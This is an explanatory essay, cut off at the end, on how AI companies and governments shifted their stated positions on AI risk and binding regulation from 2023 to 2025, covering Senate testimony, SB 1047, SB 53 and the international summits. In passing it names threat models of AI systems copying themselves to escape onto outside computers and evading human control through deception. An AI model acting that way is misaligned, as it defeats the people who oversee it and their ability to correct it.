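# How AI companies and governments changed what they said about AI risk, 2023–2025, and why

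## What companies and governments said about AI risk in 2023

In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies told lawmakers and the public that their technology might do enormous harm, and several asked governments to regulate it. That November, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England agreed that the harm could be catastrophic. By 2025 many of the same companies opposed binding rules, and governments at a follow-up summit in Paris talked mostly about economic opportunity.

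Companies may have changed what they said in public because their incentives changed, while their beliefs about the danger stayed the same. Another possibility is that people sincerely revised their views about how dangerous AI is, which remedies work, or what rivals will do. It's also possible that few individuals changed their minds, and that different people were speaking to different audiences on different occasions.

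Any of these explanations needs an accurate account of 2023, which is easy to oversimplify. What people say about AI risk, which rules they support, what they privately believe and what they do are separate, and a change in one doesn't necessarily mean a change in the others. For example, one chief executive can call AI a threat to humanity without supporting any rules, while another can ask for strict rules on models that don't exist yet but resist a mild rule on a product already on sale.

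Most of the companies discussed here are frontier firms, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google and Meta. Microsoft is included because it invested in OpenAI and owned the data centers that ran OpenAI's models. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, either because people misuse it, for example to make a biological weapon, or because humans lose control of it. Unlike a voluntary commitment, a binding rule is a legal duty with a penalty for breach.

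### Altman's Senate testimony

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared before a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. At the time, the US government imposed very few binding requirements on AI developers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described most of the administration's AI initiatives up to that month as voluntary frameworks or non-binding advice.

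Altman's written request to the senators differed from his spoken one. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". Under licensing, a developer needs government permission to build or release a model. Registration can be far lighter, requiring the developer only to tell the government what it is doing. Because Altman asked the government only to "consider" these requirements and left registration open as an alternative to licensing, his wording committed OpenAI to rather little. He added that policymakers should look at how to apply licensing worldwide, and that experts from outside the companies should help to write and update the safety standards.

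Altman went further when answering questions. In his opening statement, he still said only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Senator Lindsey Graham then asked whether developers should need a license for these tools, and Altman replied, "Yes. We've been calling for this." When Graham proposed an agency that could issue and revoke licenses, Altman said that this power should clearly be part of what an agency could do.

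Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman, testifying under oath as the head of a frontier firm, proposed three. The first was a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can withdraw the license. The second was a set of safety tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. The third was independent audits. The second proposal amounts to pre-release approval, a demanding part of licensing that lets a regulator block the release of a particular model.

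Graham had asked leading questions and Kennedy had asked what rules he wanted, but Altman put the licensing agency at the top of his own list, so it's fair to say that he asked for licensing. He did not ask for licensing of the products OpenAI was then selling. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what a licensing scheme would look like, he told her that it was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work. For existing models, he instead agreed with the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, that companies should publish test results and that independent auditors should check them. He also told the senators that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had already deployed vastly outweighed the risks.

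Altman said little about the danger itself, and he was much vaguer about it than he had been before. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry who was testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. After that, VentureBeat reported, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

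The other two witnesses disagreed about the remedy. Marcus wanted a review like the Food and Drug Administration's for new drugs, in which developers must argue that a system's benefits outweigh its harms before releasing it widely. He also wanted an agency that could recall systems after release. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted lawmakers to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and she told Graham she didn't think a new agency was necessary. Asked whether developers should need licenses, she answered, "some of them, potentially, yes".

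Senator Dick Durbin said that he couldn't recall large corporations ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. But the Associated Press article *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023) reported "no immediate sign" that Congress would write sweeping rules. Lindsay Gorman, a former White House adviser, told VentureBeat that companies had not yet launched major lobbying efforts and that the parties had not yet taken sides. The regulatory stakes, meaning how likely a binding rule is to take effect and how much it would burden those it binds, were therefore low. Altman may have been sincere, but calling for regulation exposed OpenAI to little immediate risk.

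### Superintelligence and the extinction statement

Six days later, Altman and two of OpenAI's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, described the danger much more plainly in the company's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that AI systems might conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. They also wrote that superintelligence, by which they meant systems dramatically more capable than even AGI, could pose an "existential risk", a threat to humanity's survival.

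They proposed that the leading developers coordinate, perhaps through a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast capabilities at the frontier grow each year. They thought the world would probably eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new authority would oversee any effort above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use would help make this oversight workable.

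Companies might first voluntarily adopt parts of what the proposed agency would one day require, and individual countries could then put the requirements into effect. The proposal was sweeping, but most of it depended on an agency that no one had started to build.

OpenAI's proposal also included a large exemption. Companies and open-source projects would remain free to develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The founders judged the risks of existing systems to be comparable with those of other internet technologies, and warned that holding weaker systems to similar standards would dilute the focus on superintelligence. This is in some tension with what Altman had said at the hearing, where he called independent audits of current models very important, though he may have had lighter audits in mind. Someone who held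 the views in the proposal could later oppose a rule on the models of that time without contradicting them. The argument would then be about where the threshold lay and whether models had reached it.

On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center said it wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to let experts see how many others shared that concern. *Statement on AI Extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, an announcement posted the same day, also expressed the hope that such risks would become a respectable topic of discussion.

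More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center's list also includes Sutskever and OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as well as Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, signed, as did James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The heads of two smaller developers, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, also signed.

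The senior people at some of the largest AI developers who warned of extinction in May 2023 signed under their own names and did not speak for the whole industry. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted that Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed, although Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with him, had. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon.

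The statement they signed also proposes no policy. A signatory could agree with every word and favor licensing, a treaty, more safety research or nothing in particular. So although the statement is strong evidence of what these executives were willing to say about risk, it gives almost no indication of which rules they would accept.

### Licenses from Microsoft, existing regulators from Google

Microsoft made the most detailed licensing proposal. In *Governing AI*, published on May 25, its president, Brad Smith (2023), endorsed Altman's call and backed a new regulator to run the scheme. He wrote that frontier developers had so far held themselves to high safety standards, but that society shouldn't leave such matters to "good judgment and self-restraint alone".

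Under Smith's plan, a company would need a license to build a "highly capable" model. It would notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, have internal and external experts test the model before release, and pass several checkpoints along the way. After release, it would keep monitoring the model to make sure it stayed under human control. The data centers that tested or ran these models would need their own licenses, with conditions on cybersecurity and physical security. Their operators might also have to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. Smith borrowed this idea from banking, where the law requires banks to verify their customers' identities to catch money laundering. He also wanted the law to require "safety brakes" in AI that controlled power grids or water systems.

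Smith wanted the threshold to cover only the small number of models at the frontier. He thought the amount of computation used in training was the easiest measure, but an imperfect one that wouldn't last, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. He suggested starting with it and moving quickly to a threshold based on what models can do. He also offered Microsoft's expertise to help governments set the threshold.

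Microsoft held this position for at least the next few months. In September, in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), it endorsed a legislative framework that Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had published, which included a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. The framework was not yet a bill that Congress could pass.

Google took a different approach from the start, putting opportunity ahead of responsibility and security in its white paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Kent Walker (2023), the company's president of global affairs, announced the paper in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* on May 19, three days after Altman's testimony. In the white paper, Google told governments that calls to halt technological advance were unlikely to work and risked leaving countries behind "those who embrace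 its potential". That March, Marcus and other AI experts had signed an open letter asking developers to pause work on more powerful models for six months.

Google did, however, want some binding rules, in the sense defined above. It said that regulators already overseeing particular industries should explain how their powers applied to AI. It also said that high-risk systems should undergo expert risk assessments and come with documentation of their intended uses and known dangers, and that companies that broke the rules should face "proportionate penalties". But Google defined "high-risk" by application, as a use that could significantly hurt people or property or cut off access to essential services. A lender's loan-scoring tool might well qualify, but the powerful general-purpose models that OpenAI and Microsoft proposed to license might not, because they aren't tied to a particular use.

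The split became public in June, when companies answered a Commerce Department request for comment on AI accountability. Google wrote that it preferred a "hub-and-spoke approach" to a "Department of AI". Under its plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, would advise the existing regulators. The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?*, which compared the filings, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft both wanted a new national agency with the power to license developers. Critics said this would entrench the incumbents. The article also identified NIST's lack of enforcement authority as a weakness in Google's plan. But Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023), a repost of a CNBC report, said Google's Walker was "not opposed" to a new regulator for licensing.

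Two of Google's most senior AI figures, Hassabis and Manyika, signed a warning about extinction eleven days after their employer published a policy agenda that led with economic growth. These positions are compatible, since a person can fear extinction and still prefer existing regulators. But comparing an executive's warning from 2023 with a corporate policy filing from 2025 could make a company appear to have changed its position when only the type of document had changed. The opportunity theme was already present in 2023. On November 14, less than two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Walker (2023) wrote in *An opportunity agenda for AI* that it was "time to widen the aperture" of a discussion that had centered on governance.

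### What governments asked for

The first concrete result in Washington came on July 21, when the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight commitments. A summary by the law firm Jones Day, *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), describes them as non-binding. The companies promised to test their systems for security, using both inside and outside testers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) also lists promises to guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as core intellectual property, develop ways of watermarking AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what the companies' systems could and couldn't do.

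Amazon and Meta joined this list, although no one from Amazon had signed the extinction statement and Meta's best-known scientist had refused to. Companies were evidently willing to promise security testing without voicing fear of extinction. The White House presented the promises as a beginning and said in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* that it was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation.

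President Joe Biden signed that order, Executive Order 14110, on October 30, 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies to write guidance on matters ranging from discrimination to cybersecurity. Its requirements for frontier firms relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the federal government about their training runs, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their "red-team" tests, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. The order described these models as ones that could seriously threaten security, for instance by making it easier for non-experts to create biological weapons or by evading human control through deception.

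Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. No general-purpose model then on the market was known to have crossed the higher threshold, so the order, like Altman's proposal, was aimed at the next generation of models. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

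Biden's executive order required companies to disclose test results, including alarming ones, but it created no license and gave no official the power to block a release. It came close to the registration requirement in Altman's written testimony from May, but it did not create the agency he had described in his spoken answers. Because it was an executive order and not a statute, a later president could revoke it with a signature.

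Only the European Union was close to passing a general AI law with penalties. The European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act in June 2023, while OpenAI was lobbying to soften the parts that would have affected the company.

Two days after Biden's order, on November 1, the British government opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most advanced general-purpose models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and acknowledged that people might fail to keep such systems aligned with human intentions.

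This was strong language about risk for a text that both the United States and China could accept. But the declaration did not mention extinction, and it opened with AI's "enormous global opportunities". The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and to develop their own policies, which might differ by country. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measured and limited harmful capabilities, and they resolved to meet again. The declaration set no threshold, created no inspector, and did not bind the states that endorsed it or the companies whose executives attended.

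### The dissenters

Many informed people rejected some or all of this at the time. LeCun dismissed the idea that AI threatened humanity's survival as ridiculous. Investors and free-market groups mostly objected to the proposed remedies. Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark gave a talk that September titled "2,851 Miles", the distance from Silicon Valley to Washington, which Fortune's *Big tech warns regulation stifles AI innovation* (2023) described as perhaps the clearest display of the case for putting innovation first. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told NBC in May that he worried about "premature regulation" and would much rather have "an agreement among the key players" (Fortune, 2023). In *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'*, the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected that requiring approval before release treated new AI tools as "guilty until proven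 innocent".

Researchers who studied the harms AI was already causing had a different complaint. When the March letter called for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues responded that talk of hypothetical future minds drew attention away from exploited workers, data taken without consent, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted more regulation, aimed at what companies were already doing. Like Gurley, they rejected the frontier firms' preferred framing, though they would have agreed with him on little else.

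| Speaker (2023) | Stated risk | Rule supported | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, written testimony, May 16 | Serious risks, growing with more capable models | "Consider" licensing or registration above a capability threshold | Would be, if enacted |
| Altman, spoken answers, May 16 | "Significant harm to the world" | Agency that grants and withdraws licenses; tests before release; audits | Would be, if enacted |
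| OpenAI, May 22 | Existential risk from superintelligence | International inspector above a threshold; no licenses or audits below it | Eventually; voluntary steps first |
| Signatories of the extinction statement, May 30 | Extinction | None | No |
| Smith for Microsoft, May 25 | Misuse; loss of human control | Licenses for highly capable models and their data centers; new regulator | Would be, if enacted |
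| Google, May 19 | Misuse, bias, disinformation, threats to security | Existing regulators; risk assessments and penalties for high-risk uses | Would be, if enacted |
| Seven companies at the White House, July 21 | Safety, security and trust | Eight commitments, including security testing | No |
| US executive order, October 30 | Weapons, cyberattack, evasion of human control | Reporting above a computing threshold | Yes, but only to report |
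| Bletchley signatories, November 1 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Shared research; separate national policies | No |
| LeCun | Denied a threat to human survival | None of the above proposals | n/a |

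## How companies' positions on binding rules changed in 2024 and 2025

In 2023 AI companies in the United States could call for regulation without having to back or oppose a bill. That changed in February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based. The state Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May, and by August it had a real chance of reaching the governor.

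A company's letter on a specific bill is better evidence of which binding rules it will accept than its chief executive's general call for regulation, because the company has to explain its objections. The letter is weaker evidence of what anyone at the company believes about the danger of AI.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Biden's executive order had set the same threshold for operations. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) at a cost of more than $10 million.

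The aim was to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count.

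Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

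These requirements were binding, but developers didn't need a license. Each developer judged its own model, and no state official had to approve a release. The developer had to submit its first statement of compliance within 30 days after the model went into use. The attorney general could sue over violations and ask a court for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. A new Board of Frontier Models would approve changes to the computing threshold.

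SB 1047 included two of the three rules Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023, independent audits and safety testing. It was milder than his proposal in that it did not create an agency that could grant and withdraw licenses. But it was a state bill, and Altman had asked for national rules.

### Risk, remedy and venue

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all told lawmakers that they shared SB 1047's goal of making the most capable models safe. The plainest denial of the danger came from NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta. In its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), NetChoice called the harms "entirely theoretical" and pointed out that nobody had yet misused such a model to cause mass casualties. That was correct, but the bill's purpose was to act before anybody did. It would be a mistake to attribute this view to Google or Meta, since NetChoice writes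 on behalf of all its members.

In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee that it did not support the bill as written, but would if legislators made all the changes the company proposed. Although Anthropic objected to the bill's measures, Hank Dempsey, who signed the letter for the company, wrote that there was a strong likelihood that models would soon be capable of catastrophic harm, through misuse or by acting autonomously. He also wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage that risk.

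Dempsey opposed "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a company over an inadequate protocol even if nothing had gone wrong. The draft at the time would also have created a Frontier Model Division to write guidance for developers. Dempsey argued that the state might be wrong about which precautions worked, because the companies were still finding out themselves. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

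Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers of models costing more than $100 million would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it. The state could act before any harm occurred if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a substandard protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

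This would spare officials from ruling on unsettled science and leave decisions about precautions to the people who know the models best. But a lawsuit after a mass-casualty attack comes too late for the victims, and the damages could exceed everything the company owns, which would make the threat of a lawsuit a weaker deterrent than it should be. Amodei had wanted something stricter in July 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass safety tests before release.

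Legislators accepted many of Anthropic's changes. They dropped the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm. They kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days, and a requirement that cloud companies identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. In an August 21 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". The letter was favorable but did not endorse the bill. Amodei thought companies like his could feasibly comply, and he expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps as little as one to three years.

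Meta had objected earlier, in a June letter from Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer. Sherman complained of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta had a particular reason to worry because it released the weights of its Llama models, which anyone could download and alter, and SB 1047 extended a developer's duty of reasonable care to altered copies. The final version required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled, but the duty of care would still have been harder for Meta to meet than for a company that kept its weights private.

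Google made an economic argument, telling lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). That could be true whether or not AI was dangerous. Microsoft also wrote to lawmakers, but The Markup didn't report its position. Google and Meta sent their letters before the August amendments, so some of their complaints were about clauses that legislators later removed.

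OpenAI's letter to Wiener was dated August 21, the same day as Anthropic's second letter, and addressed the amended bill (OpenAI, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, objected mainly to the state, rather than the federal government, regulating AI risks. He argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were matters of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle. If states competed for the few qualified people, he wrote, they would spread that expertise too thinly. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He objected to state agencies enforcing the bill's safety duties, such as the protocol and the tests before release, but didn't criticize the duties themselves.

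Meta raised the venue as well. Sherman warned of "regulatory fragmentation" in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

Kwon's argument was consistent with OpenAI's position in 2023, when Altman proposed a national agency and, eventually, an international one. But Kwon's letter didn't include a request for Congress to create a licensing agency or pass a federal version of SB 1047. He named three federal bills that OpenAI supported. As he described them, one would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models; one would widen access to AI research resources; and one would pay for AI education. None would have imposed duties on OpenAI comparable to those in SB 1047. Amodei agreed that in theory the federal government might be the best place to handle such risks, but feared that Congress would not act in time.

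### The veto

The Legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected NetChoice's argument that there was no problem to solve, writing that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He also did not side with OpenAI's view that regulation should be left to the federal government, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

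Newsom objected to the threshold because he thought smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones, and that a law aimed only at large models would give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

This was close to Google's 2023 approach, which focused on high-risk uses. It was awkward for OpenAI and Microsoft, which had wanted rules that applied only above a high threshold and left smaller developers alone, because Newsom faulted the bill for having such a threshold. He may have had other reasons for his decision, but his stated reasons supported a law with wider coverage, which many of the bill's opponents in the startup world would have liked even less.

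### Submissions to the White House in March 2025

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending the requirement to report on large training runs. The White House then invited comments on an AI Action Plan, asking which policies would strengthen American dominance in AI and keep burdensome requirements from hampering companies. That wording encouraged complaints about regulation, but the companies' answers still differed.

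OpenAI's submission, dated March 13, asked for preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. It proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would tell the federal government what they knew about their models' security implications and in return get relief from state laws on frontier models. The partnership would include testing. On export controls, OpenAI wanted to keep American technology away from China while making it easier to sell to countries that committed to "democratic AI".

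In 2024 Kwon argued that federal rules should replace state ones. In March 2025 OpenAI again asked the federal government to set aside state rules, but this time it offered voluntary cooperation instead of supporting binding federal rules. Of all OpenAI's documents from these two years, the March proposal is the hardest to reconcile with Altman's call for a licensing agency.

Google also asked for federal preemption, to prevent a patchwork of state laws on frontier AI development. It proposed that each developer's home government test for capabilities that mattered to national security, so that other countries could accept the results without repeating the tests. It complained that the Biden administration's export rules put a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies, which include Google.

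Anthropic didn't ask for preemption in its March 6 submission. It predicted that systems matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines might exist by late 2026 or early 2027, and much of its filing was about what could go wrong. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and get better at testing whether models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also asked for tighter controls on chip exports, while Google wanted them eased. But Anthropic didn't propose licensing or any power to block a release, and the testing it requested would have required more work from the government than from developers.

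### What Altman called disastrous

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a hearing on how to win "the AI race" with China. News reports focused on the word "disastrous". In *Transcript*, published on the website Tech Policy Press, Lima-Strong (2025) summarized Altman as saying it would be disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release, but the transcript below that summary records a different exchange.

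Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee, said that California's SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", although both houses of the state legislature had passed it, and that it would have created a kind of "DMV for AI model registration". He then asked Altman how much it would harm America's chances in the race if the country followed the EU and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

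So the question was about government approval. A company can test its models thoroughly, and a law can require it to, without an official having to approve the release. Later in the hearing, Altman called outside testing "an important part of our process today". Cruz had also loaded the question by including the word "heavy-handed", and few witnesses would defend something described that way.

Apart from the word "heavy-handed", Cruz's description was fairly close to the licensing agency that Altman himself had proposed in 2023. It didn't fit SB 1047, which required no prior approval, or the EU's AI Act, which doesn't make developers of general-purpose models wait for a government's permission to release them.

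In Altman's defense, he had said in 2023 that he wanted licensing for systems approaching AGI, not for the products of the day, and 2025 might also have been too early for it. That defense is harder to accept given his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), in which he told the committee that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI "during President Trump's time in office", which ends in January 2029. By his own forecast, the systems he had wanted to license were less than four years away, and a new federal agency could easily take that long to set up.

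In a short passage on safety in the same statement, Altman wrote that AGI would not reach its full potential "unless it's safe" and that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly, but he proposed no safety regulation. Most of the statement is about the benefits of AI and the chips, energy and data centers needed to deliver them. In Fortune's *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, Goldman (2025) noted that safety had come up dozens of times in Altman's 2023 testimony and was now notably absent, but acknowledged that the hearing was about competition with China.

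When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman answered, "No, I think some policy is good." He added that he had become more afraid that policy could go too far as he had learned more about how the world works. He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense. He was content for a government body to adopt technical standards once the industry had worked out what they should be, but he was nervous about setting them too early.

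Brad Smith of Microsoft, sitting beside him, agreed with his answer to Cruz. "We have to be very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements," he said, "including at state levels". Two years earlier, Smith had proposed licenses for highly capable models. He could have reconciled the two positions by distinguishing those few frontier models from AI in general, which Cruz had asked about, but he didn't do so in his reply, according to the transcript that Lima-Strong published. But he told another senator that the United States needed some "lightweight" national approach if it wanted to influence other countries, because "you cannot be in the game if you do nothing".

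### The moratorium, SB 53 and the EU code

That same month, Republicans in the House of Representatives added a preemption provision to a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years and contained no federal safety rules to replace them. The House passed the bill. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to keep the provision. Amodei opposed it in The New York Times, calling it "too blunt an instrument" and asking for a national transparency standard instead. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

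The vote left California free to try again, and Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53. It required the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill in early September, in a post contrasting its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The company still preferred federal rules but wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Amodei had made the same judgment a year earlier, but this time the company concluded that it should support a state bill.

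SB 53 was also easier to support than SB 1047. Late amendments cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and kept risk assessments of internally used models from the public, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation that caused harm would have exceeded $10 million for any covered model trained from scratch. The California Legislature had moved at least as far toward Anthropic's July 2024 proposal as Anthropic had moved toward the Legislature.

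The committee recorded that the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed SB 53, and that three other business associations opposed it unless legislators amended it further. OpenAI neither endorsed the bill nor fought it as openly as it had fought SB 1047. In August it wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and Meta then called it a positive step.

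The EU code that OpenAI mentioned had come out in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary and gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to assess and reduce risks that include biological weapons and loss of human control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

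Four months before they signed, OpenAI and Google had both asked the US federal government for relief from state laws. Signing was consistent with those requests. The AI Act was already in force, so the companies faced binding rules in Europe either way, and signing was probably the easier way to comply. Their signatures are therefore poor evidence that they wanted such rules. Meta's refusal is more informative about its position, because it gave up the easier route.

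### Which companies moved

OpenAI and Microsoft best fit the common account that AI companies asked for regulation in 2023 and fought it by 2025. Both had called for licensing and later opposed requiring approval before release. Google never led the call for a licensing agency. It first proposed that existing regulators penalize the misuse of high-risk systems, and its main change was to seek protection from state laws. Meta was skeptical of binding rules throughout.

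Anthropic withheld support for one California bill in 2024 but endorsed another in 2025, while OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. The rules Anthropic accepted in 2025 were weaker than the mandatory pre-release tests Amodei wanted in 2023. Still, by the end of 2025 Anthropic was the only one of the five companies to have endorsed a pending American bill that would bind it.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Movement on binding rules |
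| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Asked for a licensing agency, tests before release and audits | Opposed SB 1047; wanted federal rules instead | Asked for preemption and a voluntary partnership; Altman called prior approval "disastrous"; signed EU code | Moved away |
| Microsoft | Proposed licenses for highly capable models and their data centers | Wrote to lawmakers about SB 1047 | Smith warned against pre-approval; signed EU code | Moved away |
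| Google | Preferred existing regulators, with penalties for high-risk uses | Criticized SB 1047 as bad for AI development in California | Asked for preemption; signed EU code | Moved away, but had never led the call for licensing |
| Meta | Made voluntary White House commitments | Criticized SB 1047 over missing standards and open source | Refused to sign EU code; called SB 53 a positive step once it was law | Little movement |
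| Anthropic | Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests before release | Withheld support for SB 1047, then judged its benefits "likely" greater than its costs | Opposed the moratorium; endorsed SB 53; signed EU code | Moved toward state legislation after 2024, but for lighter rules than in 2023 |

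## How governments moved from Bletchley's focus on safety to Paris's focus on opportunity

Governments changed their message over the same two years, most visibly in what they agreed at the summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. None of the summit texts is binding, and the host strongly influences the wording, so a new host can produce a different text even if no government has changed its policy. The laws and agencies that each government kept, dropped or created at home are stronger evidence of its policy, and they don't always match the speeches.

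### What Seoul added

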